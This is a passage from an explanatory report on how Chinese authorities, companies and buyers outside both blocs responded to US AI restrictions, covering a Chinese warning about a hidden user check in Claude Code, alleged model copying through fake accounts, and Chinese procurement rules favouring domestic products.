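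Whatever their diagnosis, nearly all of them concluded that China needed to be self-reliant. After the June suspension, Z.ai posted that advanced AI "should not belong to only a few people" (Gordon 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 percent in a day. China's developers had been moving toward self-reliance since Washington restricted advanced chips in 2022, and Mythos gave them another reason.

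### Restrictions on foreign software

In January 2026, three months before Mythos, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks and Check Point, because the software might collect confidential data and send it abroad. Palo Alto Networks became one of the first members of Glasswing that April, so Chinese companies that followed the guidance gave up a product that Mythos has since helped to fix. They may have become less secure in one way while avoiding a dependence that worried their government.

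On 8 July the Chinese industry ministry's vulnerability platform warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Bork's *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*. The ministry, which also receives the flaw reports that Chinese law requires, said versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send users' location and identity details to remote servers without consent. It told companies to remove or update the tool.

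Anthropic did not deny that the code existed. One of its engineers, Thariq Shihipar, said that it had begun in March as an experiment to detect misuse and attempts to copy the model, and that the company had since removed it. A company spokesperson added that Anthropic had never allowed people in China to use the tool. The two sides largely agreed that Claude Code had contained a hidden check for signs of a Chinese user, but they disagreed about whether to call it a back door.

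The check is hidden code that its maker added deliberately, which is what Western officials fear in Chinese equipment. It apparently identified users and is not known to have let anyone take control of a machine. Anthropic has an obvious use for it because it bans Chinese-owned customers and needs some way to recognise them. But a Chinese buyer has little reason to accept that explanation, just as American officials would not accept a similar one from TP-Link.

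The warning came during a commercial dispute. In June Anthropic had told US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used some 25,000 fake accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to train a competing model. Alibaba did not comment, but it banned its staff from using Anthropic products from 10 July and told them to switch to its own coding assistant, Qoder. On 27 July, after American officials had announced investigations and sanctions over such copying, Beijing condemned "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures.

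Western companies also suffered some of the damage. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, which is a Glasswing partner, interpreted Anthropic's terms strictly, so they cut off their Hong Kong bankers' access to its models.

For equipment makers, purchasing rules matter more than a warning about one tool. Under a State Council notice of September 2025, Chinese government buyers have had to favour domestic products since 1 January 2026. When a domestic and a foreign product compete, the buyer takes 20 percent off the domestic product's price before comparing the two, regardless of which has fewer flaws. Goods that a foreign company makes in China can qualify, so the rule favours factories in China much as the American router rule favours factories in the United States.

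A Western maker would therefore gain little in the Chinese public sector from scanning with Mythos. If a foreign controller costs 100,000 yuan, a Chinese competitor's controller that costs 120,000 yuan is treated as costing 96,000 and wins on price. The foreign maker would have to persuade the buyer that better security was worth the difference, and its case would rest on a tool that Chinese companies are not allowed to use.

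### Buyers outside both blocs

Evidence that one supplier's code was much safer could have the most effect in countries that have not taken a side in the rivalry. Mobile operators in Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Kenya run networks on Huawei equipment but can also buy from Ericsson and Nokia, so such evidence could in principle influence which supplier they choose.

Many developing countries already use Chinese AI models, mainly because of their price. According to Gordon, DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs $3.48 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 costs $50. In the week before 16 June, the four most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were all Chinese. The June suspension began only on the Friday of that week, so it can't explain much of that ranking.

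Analysts expected the suspension to push buyers further in the same direction. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research said it would help Chinese open-source models grow, and that ambitious states, including in the Middle East, would try to build their own. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argued in September that America's bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. Most buyers who reacted publicly were American allies. The founder of the South Korean start-up Upstage called for self-reliance, and Japan suggested turning to OpenAI, another American company.

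No government or operator outside the two blocs appears to have cited the suspension as a reason to buy Chinese network equipment. The connection would be indirect, because a state that fears losing an American model can switch to a Chinese one without replacing its base stations, and Nokia's and Ericsson's equipment kept working throughout the 18 days.

The open-weight models may also let those buyers look for flaws themselves. An operator in Nairobi that could never have joined Glasswing can rent computers, run K3.1 Pro on them and search its own equipment, if its contracts allow. It could use the same tool to compare Huawei's base stations and Cisco's routers. But few operators in poorer countries can spare engineers to sort through hundreds of results, and they would still depend on the supplier for every fix.
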